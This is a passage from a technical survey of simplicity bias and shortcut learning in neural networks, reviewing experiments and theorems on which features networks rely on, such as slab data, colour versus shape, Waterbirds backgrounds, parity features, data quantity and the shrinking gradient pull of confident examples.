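where each output weight *v*ⱼ is fixed at +1/√*k* or −1/√*k* and training changes only the hidden weights *w*ⱼ. Suppose that these start small and random, and that the number of training examples is at least of order *d*². Then, after a constant number of gradient steps, the following holds with high probability:

- The test error is at most 1/poly(*d*), so it shrinks quickly as *d* grows.
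- The weight of each hidden unit on the linear coordinate is close to 2/√*k* in size.
- Its weight on the slab coordinate is at most of order 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*).

The linear weight is therefore larger than the slab weight by a factor of at least order √*d*, where √*d* is 100 for 10,000 coordinates. The slab weight hardly moves from its random starting value because *x*₂ averages zero in both classes and so is uncorrelated with the label. By the end of these steps, nearly every example's score is close to the value where the loss reaches zero, so further training has little left to change.

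### Reliable features lose to a simpler one

Simplicity bias can also lower ordinary held-out accuracy. Shah and colleagues made 10% of the linear feature's values uninformative, so that the best classifier using it alone would be 95% accurate. They combined it with 49 seven-slab features, each of which was enough for 100% accuracy. Six fully connected networks trained on all the features reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, and shuffling the linear feature's values reduced their accuracy to 50%. When trained on the slab features alone, the same networks reached about 100%.

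The researchers chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly. They fitted most of the ambiguous examples without learning a slab rule that worked on new ones.

Reliance on one feature also makes a network easy to attack. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all *d* features would resist changes up to a size proportional to √*d*, because an attacker would have to alter many features. Altering just one feature could make the trained networks misclassify an input. Shah and colleagues looked for universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors when added to many inputs. In the first slab dataset, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear feature, and in the stacked images, 99.3% fell on the digit.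 Perturbations found for one network also worked on others, presumably because all had learned the same feature.

Shah and colleagues tried two common ways of making networks more robust. One was ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks and helps if the networks make different errors. When all the features were five-slabs, independently trained networks used different ones, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. When one feature was linear but half of its values were uninformative, every network used it and was right about 75% of the time. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% because their members made the same mistakes.

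Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, also failed. In a test with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab features, a classifier could withstand changes of size 0.62 by using all 20 features, but only 0.30 by using the five-slabs alone. Adversarially trained networks learned to combine several five-slabs and withstood changes up to about 0.25. When trained against changes of 0.30 or more, the networks stopped learning and scored 50% instead of starting to use the seven-slabs.

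Adversarial training on the stacked images raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. Their table shows an accuracy of about 50% when the vehicle half of the image is shuffled, which would mean that the networks relied on the vehicles. The column is probably mislabelled, since its figures match those for shuffled digits elsewhere in the paper.

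### Colour before shape, and shape before texture

Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) looked for a sign, before training, of which feature a network would prefer. They generated images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They froze each network and measured a feature's decodability, which is how well a linear classifier can be trained to read the feature from the network's internal activations.

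Even a network with random weights carries much information about its input. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to decode and texture was hardest, though decoding accuracy was well above chance for all three. The order was the same for ResNet-50.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of the features were fully predictive and the third was irrelevant. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape was much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more decodable. Untrained networks showed the same order of decodability. In some layers, training made the less decodable of the two predictive features even harder to decode than before.

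The match is suggestive, but it rests on only two pairs of features, and a random guess would get both right one time in four. The second architecture adds little evidence because its untrained order was the same. The image experiments also measured what the networks represented, which may differ from what they used to make predictions.

Hermann and Lampinen's second experiment directly measured how much a network relied on each feature. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and cannot be computed by a linear layer. They fixed the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested its use of each feature by making the other uninformative.

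When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network used the hard one. But when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8, the network already preferred it, although the hard feature was right more often. If the two features make errors independently, only the hard feature is right in 18% of cases and only the easy one in 8%, so a network that follows the easy feature is wrong in about 69% of the cases where they disagree. Again, the preferred feature was the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

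The hard feature could be decoded reliably from the trained network only when the network was using it. The easy feature could be decoded fairly well even when it didn't predict the label. Finding a simple feature in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Evidence from less artificial data

The reviewers of Shah and colleagues' NeurIPS paper praised the experiments but questioned how broadly the results apply. Most of the data were artificial. One reviewer pointed out that one can always construct data on which a learner with a given bias will fail. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats the others on average over all possible tasks. The same reviewer asked whether MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10, and another objected to the claim that simplicity bias "explains" failures seen in practice.

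These criticisms of the broadest claims are fair. The experiments show how strong the bias can be when features differ sharply in simplicity, but not how often this happens in ordinary data, where the intended feature may itself be simple and designers rarely know all the features.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines networks trained on images whose classes differ in texture. It divides the images into low-frequency components, which vary gradually across the picture, and high-frequency components, which carry fine detail. The networks often learned from a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better. This resembles the case in which a network used one linear feature instead of 49 better slabs, but here the researchers did not add the features to the data.

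In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) looked for the bias in data without planted features. They call a network biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions contain enough information to classify well. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 output features of a frozen ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To test whether the network relied on the few important directions, they mixed two examples, taking those directions from one and the remaining directions from the other.

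| Data | Important directions | Ordinary accuracy | Other directions shuffled | Important directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs), two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST digits with CIFAR vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

The small networks depended on very few directions, but a direction is not the same as a feature such as colour or shape. A linear classifier with the score 3*s* + *p* depends on only one direction, yet it uses both *s* and *p*. These results therefore show that the small networks computed something close to a linear function, but not that they ignored a feature a person would recognise. The results also concern only the last stage of the system, since the ResNet-50 itself did not change.

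### Later theory

Morwani and colleagues also proved a more general theorem than the one from 2020. They assume that the features vary independently within each class and that exactly one of them is linear. If an extremely wide network with one hidden layer starts from suitable weights, training converges, and some further technical conditions hold, the network's output depends only on the linear feature, however many other features could separate the classes. Shah and colleagues used the hinge loss in their theorem, whereas Morwani and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Another NeurIPS reviewer had suggested that cross-entropy might cause the bias, but the bias also arises with the hinge loss, which partly answers that suggestion.

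The theorem requires the linear feature to separate the classes by a distance of at least 2 and the other features to separate them by at most 1. The simplest feature is therefore also the one that separates the classes most widely, so the theorem cannot show whether simplicity or separation determines the network's choice. Shah and colleagues state that their own result still holds when the linear feature separates the classes by much less than the slab feature does.

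The two theorems also seem to conflict because they use different definitions of margin. Shah and colleagues define it as the distance an input must move before the prediction changes, and they describe reliance on one feature as a failure to find the classifier with the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues define it as the lowest score that the network gives to a correct label, with the total size of its weights held constant. In their setting, training does find a maximum-margin classifier, and that classifier uses only the linear feature. A network can maximize this second kind of margin even when a small change to an input would change its prediction.

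Neither theorem covers data without a linear feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks that have one hidden layer and start from very small weights. Early in training, each hidden unit changes almost independently of the others. Its direction *v* moves towards a maximum of |*G*(*v*)|, where

G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(v, xᵢ)

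and φ(*v*, *x*ᵢ) is the unit's output on example *i*. In effect, *G* measures how well one unit alone agrees with the labels. Units that reach a maximum grow quickly and the others stay small, so a few directions come to determine the prediction. The number of these directions depends on the data and not on the width of the network.

Data arranged in an XOR pattern has four such directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on such data, and nearly every unit lined up with one of the four. They also proved that a wide network keeps only these four directions in the long run if a four-unit network does, and they supported that assumption with simulations.

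They then trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the stacked images, in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. At various points in training, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict the photograph's class from the network's last layer, using images that paired digits and photographs at random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone and 10% for guessing. Accuracy for the digits was about 99%. In one version of the test, accuracy for the photographs fell by about eight percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. Long training can therefore remove information that would have been useful after a distribution shift.

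A network can thus contain information about a feature that has no effect on its predictions. This may explain an apparent conflict with *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which examines the strongest components of networks trained on the stacked images and concludes that they generally respond to the photographs. Shah and colleagues instead tested whether the photographs changed the output, which is what matters for predicting what happens when the digits stop being reliable.

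### What counts as simple

Counting linear pieces requires knowing exactly how a feature's values are distributed, which is easy for slabs but impossible for a feature like the shape of a bird. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that several existing measures depend on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequencies instead.

Other researchers measure the simplicity of the whole function a network computes. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues list a network's outputs for every possible input and measure how far the list can be compressed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues instead use total variation. They track the network's output along a straight line from one training example to another, add up how much it rises and falls,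 and average this total over many pairs of examples.

| Measure | Used by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces needed to classify by the feature | Shah and colleagues | the exact distribution of the feature |
| Decodability from an untrained network | Hermann and Lampinen | examples labelled with the feature |
| Number of input directions that affect the output | Morwani and colleagues | a trained network |
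| Length of a compressed description | Mingard and colleagues, Marty and colleagues | a way to write down and compress the function |
| Total variation of the output | Teney and colleagues | a trained network and training examples |

These measures can disagree, and a function with a short description can still be hard for an ordinary network to learn. Addition modulo 27, in which the sum returns to zero after 26, has a very short description, but its total variation is high because its output jumps repeatedly as the inputs change. Teney and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks took about ten times as long to learn this task as networks with an activation function designed for it.

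Decodability from the untrained network is the most practical of these measures for predicting the choice, because it requires no formula for the feature and takes the architecture into account. The engineer passes labelled examples through the untrained network and trains one linear classifier for each feature. The features must vary independently in these examples, or the classifier for one feature can succeed by using the other. If each feature has its own channel, shuffling the channels produces suitable examples. As a second check, the engineer can train a network on each channel alone and compare the training times. In Wolnitza and Dellen's experiment, for example, the network relied on the cue that was much faster to learn.

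### Why the bias usually helps

A network without a preference for simple functions would fail to generalize on most tasks. Mingard and colleagues showed this with functions that take seven bits and return one, training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

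Neural networks do much better because their architecture makes simple functions more likely before training. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, but the probability that a network with random weights computes any particular one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so complex functions don't dominate even though there are far more of them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the study, concludes that this balance, together with the structure of real data, explains much of the success of neural networks.

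Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the initial weights of deep networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. These networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but when the target function was simple, they made many more errors on new inputs than networks with smaller initial weights. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex. Changing the size of the initial weights had almost no effect on the bias of ReLU networks. This may be why Shah and colleagues found no effect either, since they varied the activation function and the size of the initial weights in separate experiments.

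*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls the preference for simple features in large time-series forecasting models more of a "design goal" than a bias, because it helps prevent overfitting. The paper also cites evidence that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn effects that involve few inputs before those that involve many.

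A preference for simple functions helps only if the simplest function that fits the data is close to the right one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is unlikely for problems that took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades. If a very simple solution seems to work on such a problem, it probably relies on a shortcut. The paper suggests training a small network to detect shortcuts. If the network scores well on a hard task, the data may contain one.

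This argument is compatible with the results on seven-bit functions. A preference for simplicity eliminates a vast number of functions that would fail on any new input, but when an intended feature and a shortcut both fit the labels, simplicity does not indicate which one is intended.

### Activation functions that change the preference

Shah and colleagues attributed simplicity bias to standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small batches of examples. Teney and colleagues argue that it comes mainly from the architecture, especially the activation function. Studies of untrained networks support this view, because they find a preference for simple functions before any training.

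To test this, they described the activation function with about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve validation accuracy, and the process started again with new random weights. Other networks could use the resulting function from the beginning of training.

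Teney and colleagues applied the method to ten-class images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph indicated the class, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the same training images, optimising the activation function for either the photographs or the digits shifted the network's reliance towards that feature. The four activation functions that Shah and colleagues compared are all smooth or nearly straight curves that never decrease, which may be why switching between them had no effect.

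How much changing the bias helped depended on the task. For ordinary image classification, the search produced activation functions very similar to those already in use and improved accuracy only slightly. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had already found a nearly optimal choice for such tasks by trial and error. On 16 datasets of tabular data, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which cope better with abrupt changes. On 22 algorithmic tasks, a single function learned for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

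The method has two drawbacks as a way to stop a network from using a shortcut. First, Teney and colleagues could find an activation function that favoured the photographs only by using validation images in which the photograph indicated the class and the digit did not. Such images come from the empty cells, so a designer with underspecified data may not have them. Second, networks that trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on the digits. Even before that, accuracy based on the photographs never reached that of a network trained on photographs with no competing cue.

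## Predicting the choice: signal strength, reliability, architecture and amount of data

A network may favour a feature because it is simple, because it takes up more of the input than other features, or because it predicts the label more reliably. The architecture and the amount of data also affect the choice. To predict which feature a network will use, an engineer needs to know how strongly each influence counts against the others.

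### Two features of adjustable strength

In 2023, Hermann and colleagues built a data generator that varies predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature, their name for the intended one. Both numbers follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on y·μ_s and y·μ_c. The sign of each number predicts the label, so μ sets the feature's predictivity. The sign matches the label 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04.

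The generator then turns the two hidden numbers into an input of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. There are two ways to change a feature's availability without changing how often it is right:

- **Amplification** is the factor α. Raising it has the same effect as copying the feature into more input units or stretching its range of values.
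- **Nesting** passes a feature's part of the input through a number of random nonlinear layers, which a network must undo to recover the feature.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test a trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and compute

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|,

where ŷ is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The result is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. To get the shortcut bias, they subtract the reliance of linear discriminant analysis, the statistically best classifier for bell curves of this kind.

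In their main test case, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature has 0.9, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Using the shortcut improves accuracy by less than one percentage point over using the core feature alone.

### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

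When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, eight-layer networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues examined one such case, in which the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85, the core feature's was 0.9, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut in this case.

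When the features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, small networks of ReLU or tanh units had a larger shortcut bias than the same networks with linear units. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification, in that networks preferred a feature behind few random layers to one behind many.

In a linear model, a feature with a larger scale is learned faster at first, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the size of its input, and the weight's effect on the output is proportional to that size again. Amplifying a feature 64 times therefore makes its contribution to the output change 64², or 4,096, times as fast at the start of training. But if training continues until the squared error is as low as possible, the weights compensate exactly for the difference in scale. This is consistent with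 the small bias of the linear networks.

### The kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and ReLU networks mathematically. During training, a very wide network behaves much like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of two inputs for a linear network. For a ReLU network, it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

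To measure how much the kernel predictor depends on feature 1 or 2, they rescale that feature slightly and calculate how well the new predictions align with the old ones. The sensitivity ζ is a derivative of this alignment with respect to the scale. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal whatever the scales of the features. In a ReLU network,

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = C·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²),

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications and C is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If μ is the same for both features, this is always the more amplified one. If the values of μ are 1.04 and 1.28, as in the main test case, the shortcut has the larger product once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

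The formula gives only the direction of the bias and rests on several approximations. The network must be extremely wide, and a quadratic function replaces the exact ReLU kernel. The derivatives of the alignment first differ between the two features at the ninth order. The derivation also assumes that the examples of each class lie so close together that both features are right almost every time, whatever their μ. The theorem therefore fits fully predictive features best, and for these the product aμ measures how far apart a feature places the two classes in the input.

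Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small spread "somewhat risky" because real data are scattered. They study data in clusters. In the large clusters the shortcut agrees with the label, and in the small ones it disagrees. Suppose that the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. A linear network that minimises the squared error then gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

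w_k = π_k / (σ² + π_k),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 45% of the data each and two small ones with 5% each. If σ² is 0.01, the weight for a large cluster is only 1.2 times that for a small one. If σ² is 0.5, it is 5.2 times as large.

So a linear network can also lean towards the shortcut, though this does not refute Hermann and colleagues' theorem. The least-squares solution is the best linear predictor, so some of its reliance on the large clusters is statistically justified. In fully underspecified data, the small clusters would be empty.

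The choice of loss matters more in practice. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, but Puli and colleagues used cross-entropy, and their linear model did follow the shortcut with the larger scale. A linear classifier is therefore not necessarily safe from differences in scale.

### Features that cover more of an image

In an image, the nearest equivalent of amplification is the number of pixels a feature covers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested its effect with ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class had its own pair of features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and either one identified the class. They trained a ResNet-18, then showed it images that combined features from two classes and counted how often each feature determined the answer.

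A feature's success rose roughly in proportion to its pixel count. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the networks' preferences reversed. Once size was taken into account, the networks showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture. Hermann and Lampinen's ranking of colour over shape and shape over texture may therefore depend on how large each feature was in their images.

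Each of three kinds of noise reduced the network's preference for the blue circle. Wolff and Wolff varied the circle's hue from image to image, shifted it towards the green of another class, and left the circle out of some training images.

Size can also distort tests of trained networks. In the 2019 benchmark of conflicting shapes and textures, the texture fills the whole picture, including the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape in 21% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. When Wolff and Wolff made the background white, this figure rose to 66%. When they also halved the size of the object, which reduces its area proportionally more than the length of its outline, the figure rose to 88%.

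Hermann and colleagues repeated the size test with their own measure of bias. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours were the two features, and the circle was between one and five times as large as the square. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied on its colour more than the best classifier would, even if that colour was less predictive.

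### Birds and their backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues tested availability on more natural images with the Waterbirds dataset, in which photographs of birds are pasted onto land or water scenes. The type of bird indicated the correct label in 99% of the training images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 improved on birds in their usual surroundings and got worse on birds in the wrong surroundings. Both changes were much larger than for the best classifier, so predictivity alone could not explain the network's reliance on the background. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where a network trained to predict the label "attractive" also used whether the person was smiling.

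They then made the background less available. They enlarged the bird, removed the background from up to eight squares of a nine-square grid, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. These changes made networks rely more on the bird and raised their accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Backgrounds also affected a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and had only its final layer retrained.

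This is good evidence that the size and clarity of a background affect the choice, but it does not isolate availability as cleanly as the generator does. Hermann and colleagues controlled how often the background matched the label, but heavy blur or noise can also lower the background's predictivity in practice by making land harder to tell from water. Enlarging the bird hides the background but also makes the bird more visible. Training a network on the altered backgrounds alone would show how much information they still carry.

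For ordinary datasets, Lim and colleagues propose an availability score that does not require an adjustable generator:

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖).

Here g is the list of labels a feature would give to a sample of images. K is the network's kernel matrix, which records how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. The score is high if images that the feature groups together also affect one another strongly during training.

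On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, the score was higher for the shortcut than for the true label. On handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner, the score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven pixels. However, Lim and colleagues identified the shortcuts in the photographs by inspecting the predictions of trained networks, so they have not shown that the score can be used to identify an unknown shortcut in advance. They also found that the score can fail to reveal one shortcut when a stronger one dominates the labels.

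### How the amount of data changes the choice

The compression account of Marty and colleagues also predicts how many training examples it takes to change a network's choice of feature. In this account, a learner minimises L + N·D, where L is the length of the model's description in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of excess bits needed to encode each label. The values of L and D in the following example are invented.

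| Feature used | L | D | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 200 | 0.5 | **700** | 5,200 | 500,200 |
| Robust feature | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | **2,500** | 52,000 |
| Complex cue that holds only in the training data | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** |

The preferred feature changes at the N where two totals are equal, which is the difference in L divided by the difference in D. The learner moves from the shortcut to the robust feature at (2,000 − 200) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 4,000 examples, and from the robust feature to the complex cue at (20,000 − 2,000) / 0.05 = 360,000 examples. It prefers the robust feature only between 4,000 and 360,000 examples.

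A more reliable shortcut narrows this range. If it required 0.1 excess bits instead of 0.5, the lower limit would rise from 4,000 to 36,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues measured L so that they could apply the formula to a real network. They shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on increasingly large samples of these data, and measured the loss on the examples that came next. L is the total excess loss before the network reaches its final performance. By this definition, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

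One test of the account used small fully connected networks trained to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In the first experiment, the digit always gave the correct label, while its colour, red or green, matched the label 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In the second experiment, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit, and colour alone did not predict the label. A pattern in the last column of pixels determined which of two colour-to-label codes applied, so the pattern and colour together gave the label exactly. To use this cue, the network had to memorise 100 patterns. It relied on the digit when trained on a moderate number of examples but switched to the pattern and colour when trained on many, so the extra data made it worse for a user who wanted a digit reader.

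The predicted switching points were close to the observed ones across all versions of the task, with a correlation of 0.976. This is the most precise prediction so far of which feature a network uses, but the evidence comes from one type of small network and one artificial task. Measuring L also takes many training runs, because each point on the curve requires a new network.

The formula assumes that a learner uses one feature at a time. The networks in the experiment switched between features gradually, and near a switching point they may have used both. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks retain spurious features even after they have fully learned the core ones. A shortcut may therefore still affect some predictions even when the data set is large enough to make the robust feature dominant.

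### Transformers and plain networks on parity features

Architecture can determine whether a network learns a reliable but complex feature at all. Paren compared a small transformer with a plain multilayer network on parity features. Each feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a particular half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn which bits count. There are six ways to choose half the bits in a 4-bit string and 924 in a 12-bit string, so longer strings are less available. Random errors set each feature's predictivity.

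With a single noiseless feature and 8,000 examples, both networks learned strings of up to 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the plain network learned strings of 22 bits. For the transformer, the benefit of more data depended on how long it was trained, as its results on 18-bit strings show.

| Training examples | Accuracy after 10,000 steps (training / test) | Accuracy after 1.25 steps per example (training / test) |
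|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set in 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it failed to fit even the training data. The compression account does not cover this effect, because it describes what a learner would finally choose, not how long training takes. An engineer who adds data to make a network switch features may also have to train it longer.

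The plain network often memorised the errors in noisy data and did badly on clean test examples, while the transformer more often found the underlying rule. But the transformer had more trouble with long strings. Larger training sets widened both differences.

Paren also gave the networks several features at once. In one dataset, an 8-bit feature had a predictivity of 0.85, and a second feature varied in length from 6 to 12 bits and in predictivity from 0.5 to 1. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case. This agrees with the compression account.

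The networks did worse when one perfect feature competed with five weak ones that were each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five weak features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data but used the perfect feature poorly once it had 10 bits or more, unless the weak features had only two bits each. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising could not help, the plain network improved and the transformer often got worse.

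The transformer's tolerance of noise may not extend beyond functions like parity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean inputs. The transformers did well on parity and on majority votes among an odd number of bits, where they beat LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. They typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

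Suppose, for example, that the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 0.25. If all three noisy bits are 1, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction on noisy data is therefore always 0. This rule is simpler than the true one, but it misses every positive case on clean data. For parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, the true rule is also the best rule for noisy inputs. Peters and colleagues argue that for most other functions the best rule for noisy inputs is simpler than the true one, and that a bias towards simplicity leads transformers to it.

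Paren's comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain network, used a lower learning rate and, unlike the plain network, included dropout and weight decay. Every feature was a parity, and no dataset paired two fully predictive features. The results can suggest which architecture will struggle with a complex feature, but they do not directly show which of two fully predictive features either architecture would choose.

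### Networks that followed the most predictive feature

An experiment with people and networks suggests that networks do not keep to a preferred type of feature regardless of its reliability. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) created figures from coloured patches arranged in five segments. The layout of the segments, which they call the shape, indicated one of five categories. So did a second feature, which depended on the version of the task: the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. They trained a ResNet-50 and taught the same categories to 25 people for each version.

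| Predictivity of the features | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 100%, second feature 100% | favoured the second feature but learned something about shape in three of four versions | used shape, except that 13 of 25 used the colour of the whole figure |
| Shape 80%, second feature 100% | relied almost entirely on the second feature | used shape, except that 18 of 25 used the colour of the whole figure |

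The ResNet-50 in this experiment had been pretrained on ImageNet. Malhotra and colleagues also tried a version trained on images designed to make networks classify by shape, and froze all but its last layer. It still relied on the second feature when that feature was more predictive. A network's preferences from earlier training are therefore a weak basis for predicting which feature it will use when another feature is more predictive in the new data.

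These results are fairly easy to reconcile with the generator experiments. The network already favoured the second feature when both were equally predictive, so making that feature more reliable strengthened the existing preference. Making shape the more reliable feature would be a harder test. The experiments also show that pixel counts can mispredict which feature a network will use, because the network preferred the colour of one segment out of five to a shape formed by the whole figure. It is also unclear how to count a shape's pixels, since the shape depends on how the segments are arranged.

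Human perception is an even poorer guide to which feature a network will use. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue, participants averaged 21% accuracy with the segment colour and 17% with the single patch, where guessing gives 20%. Another group did no better when told what to look for and given more time. The network learned both features easily. A designer who checks a dataset by eye may therefore miss the feature that the network will use.

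### A checklist for forecasting the choice

An engineer can make the following five checks before training the full network. Researchers have not tested all five on the same set of features, so there is no established rule for which to trust when their results differ. In that case, a trial run followed by a test on inputs for which the features predict different labels is more reliable than any of the five checks.

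| Check | Forecast | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network on each channel alone and compare held-out accuracy | With enough data and training, the network uses the more predictive feature | Holds for pairs of parity features, coloured digits and the segmented figures; fails when the weaker feature is much larger or simpler |
| Decode each feature from the untrained network | The network uses the feature that is easier to decode | Two pairs of image features and one pair of bit-string features |
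| Compare the features' scales or pixel counts | The network uses the larger feature | Holds for artificial data, simple drawings and Waterbirds; fails for small coloured segments |
| Count the examples that each single-channel network needs | The network uses the feature that needs fewer, until its errors outweigh the saving | Accurate for a small fully connected network on coloured digits; untested on large networks |
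| Consider the architecture | Deeper nonlinear networks lean more towards large features; transformers tolerate noise but struggle with complex features | Depth: plain networks on one kind of artificial data; transformers: small models on parity and similar functions |

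## Why training stops once one feature fits the labels

As a network becomes more confident about a training example, that example changes the weights less. If a single feature makes the network confident about every example, the weights then change too little for it to learn much about the other features. This explains why a network that could learn a second feature often doesn't. Networks also rely on shortcuts that are wrong for some of the training examples, which this mechanism does not explain, and researchers have proposed several others for that.

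### The pull of one example

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the network's logit. The margin *m* = *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive if the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss for two classes, known as logistic loss or cross-entropy, is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Gradient descent changes each weight *w* in proportion to

−∂ℓ/∂w = 1/(1 + exp(m)) × ∂m/∂w.

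The first factor is the example's pull on the weights, and it is the same for every weight.

| Margin | Pull | Reduction since margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 75 times |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 11,000 times |

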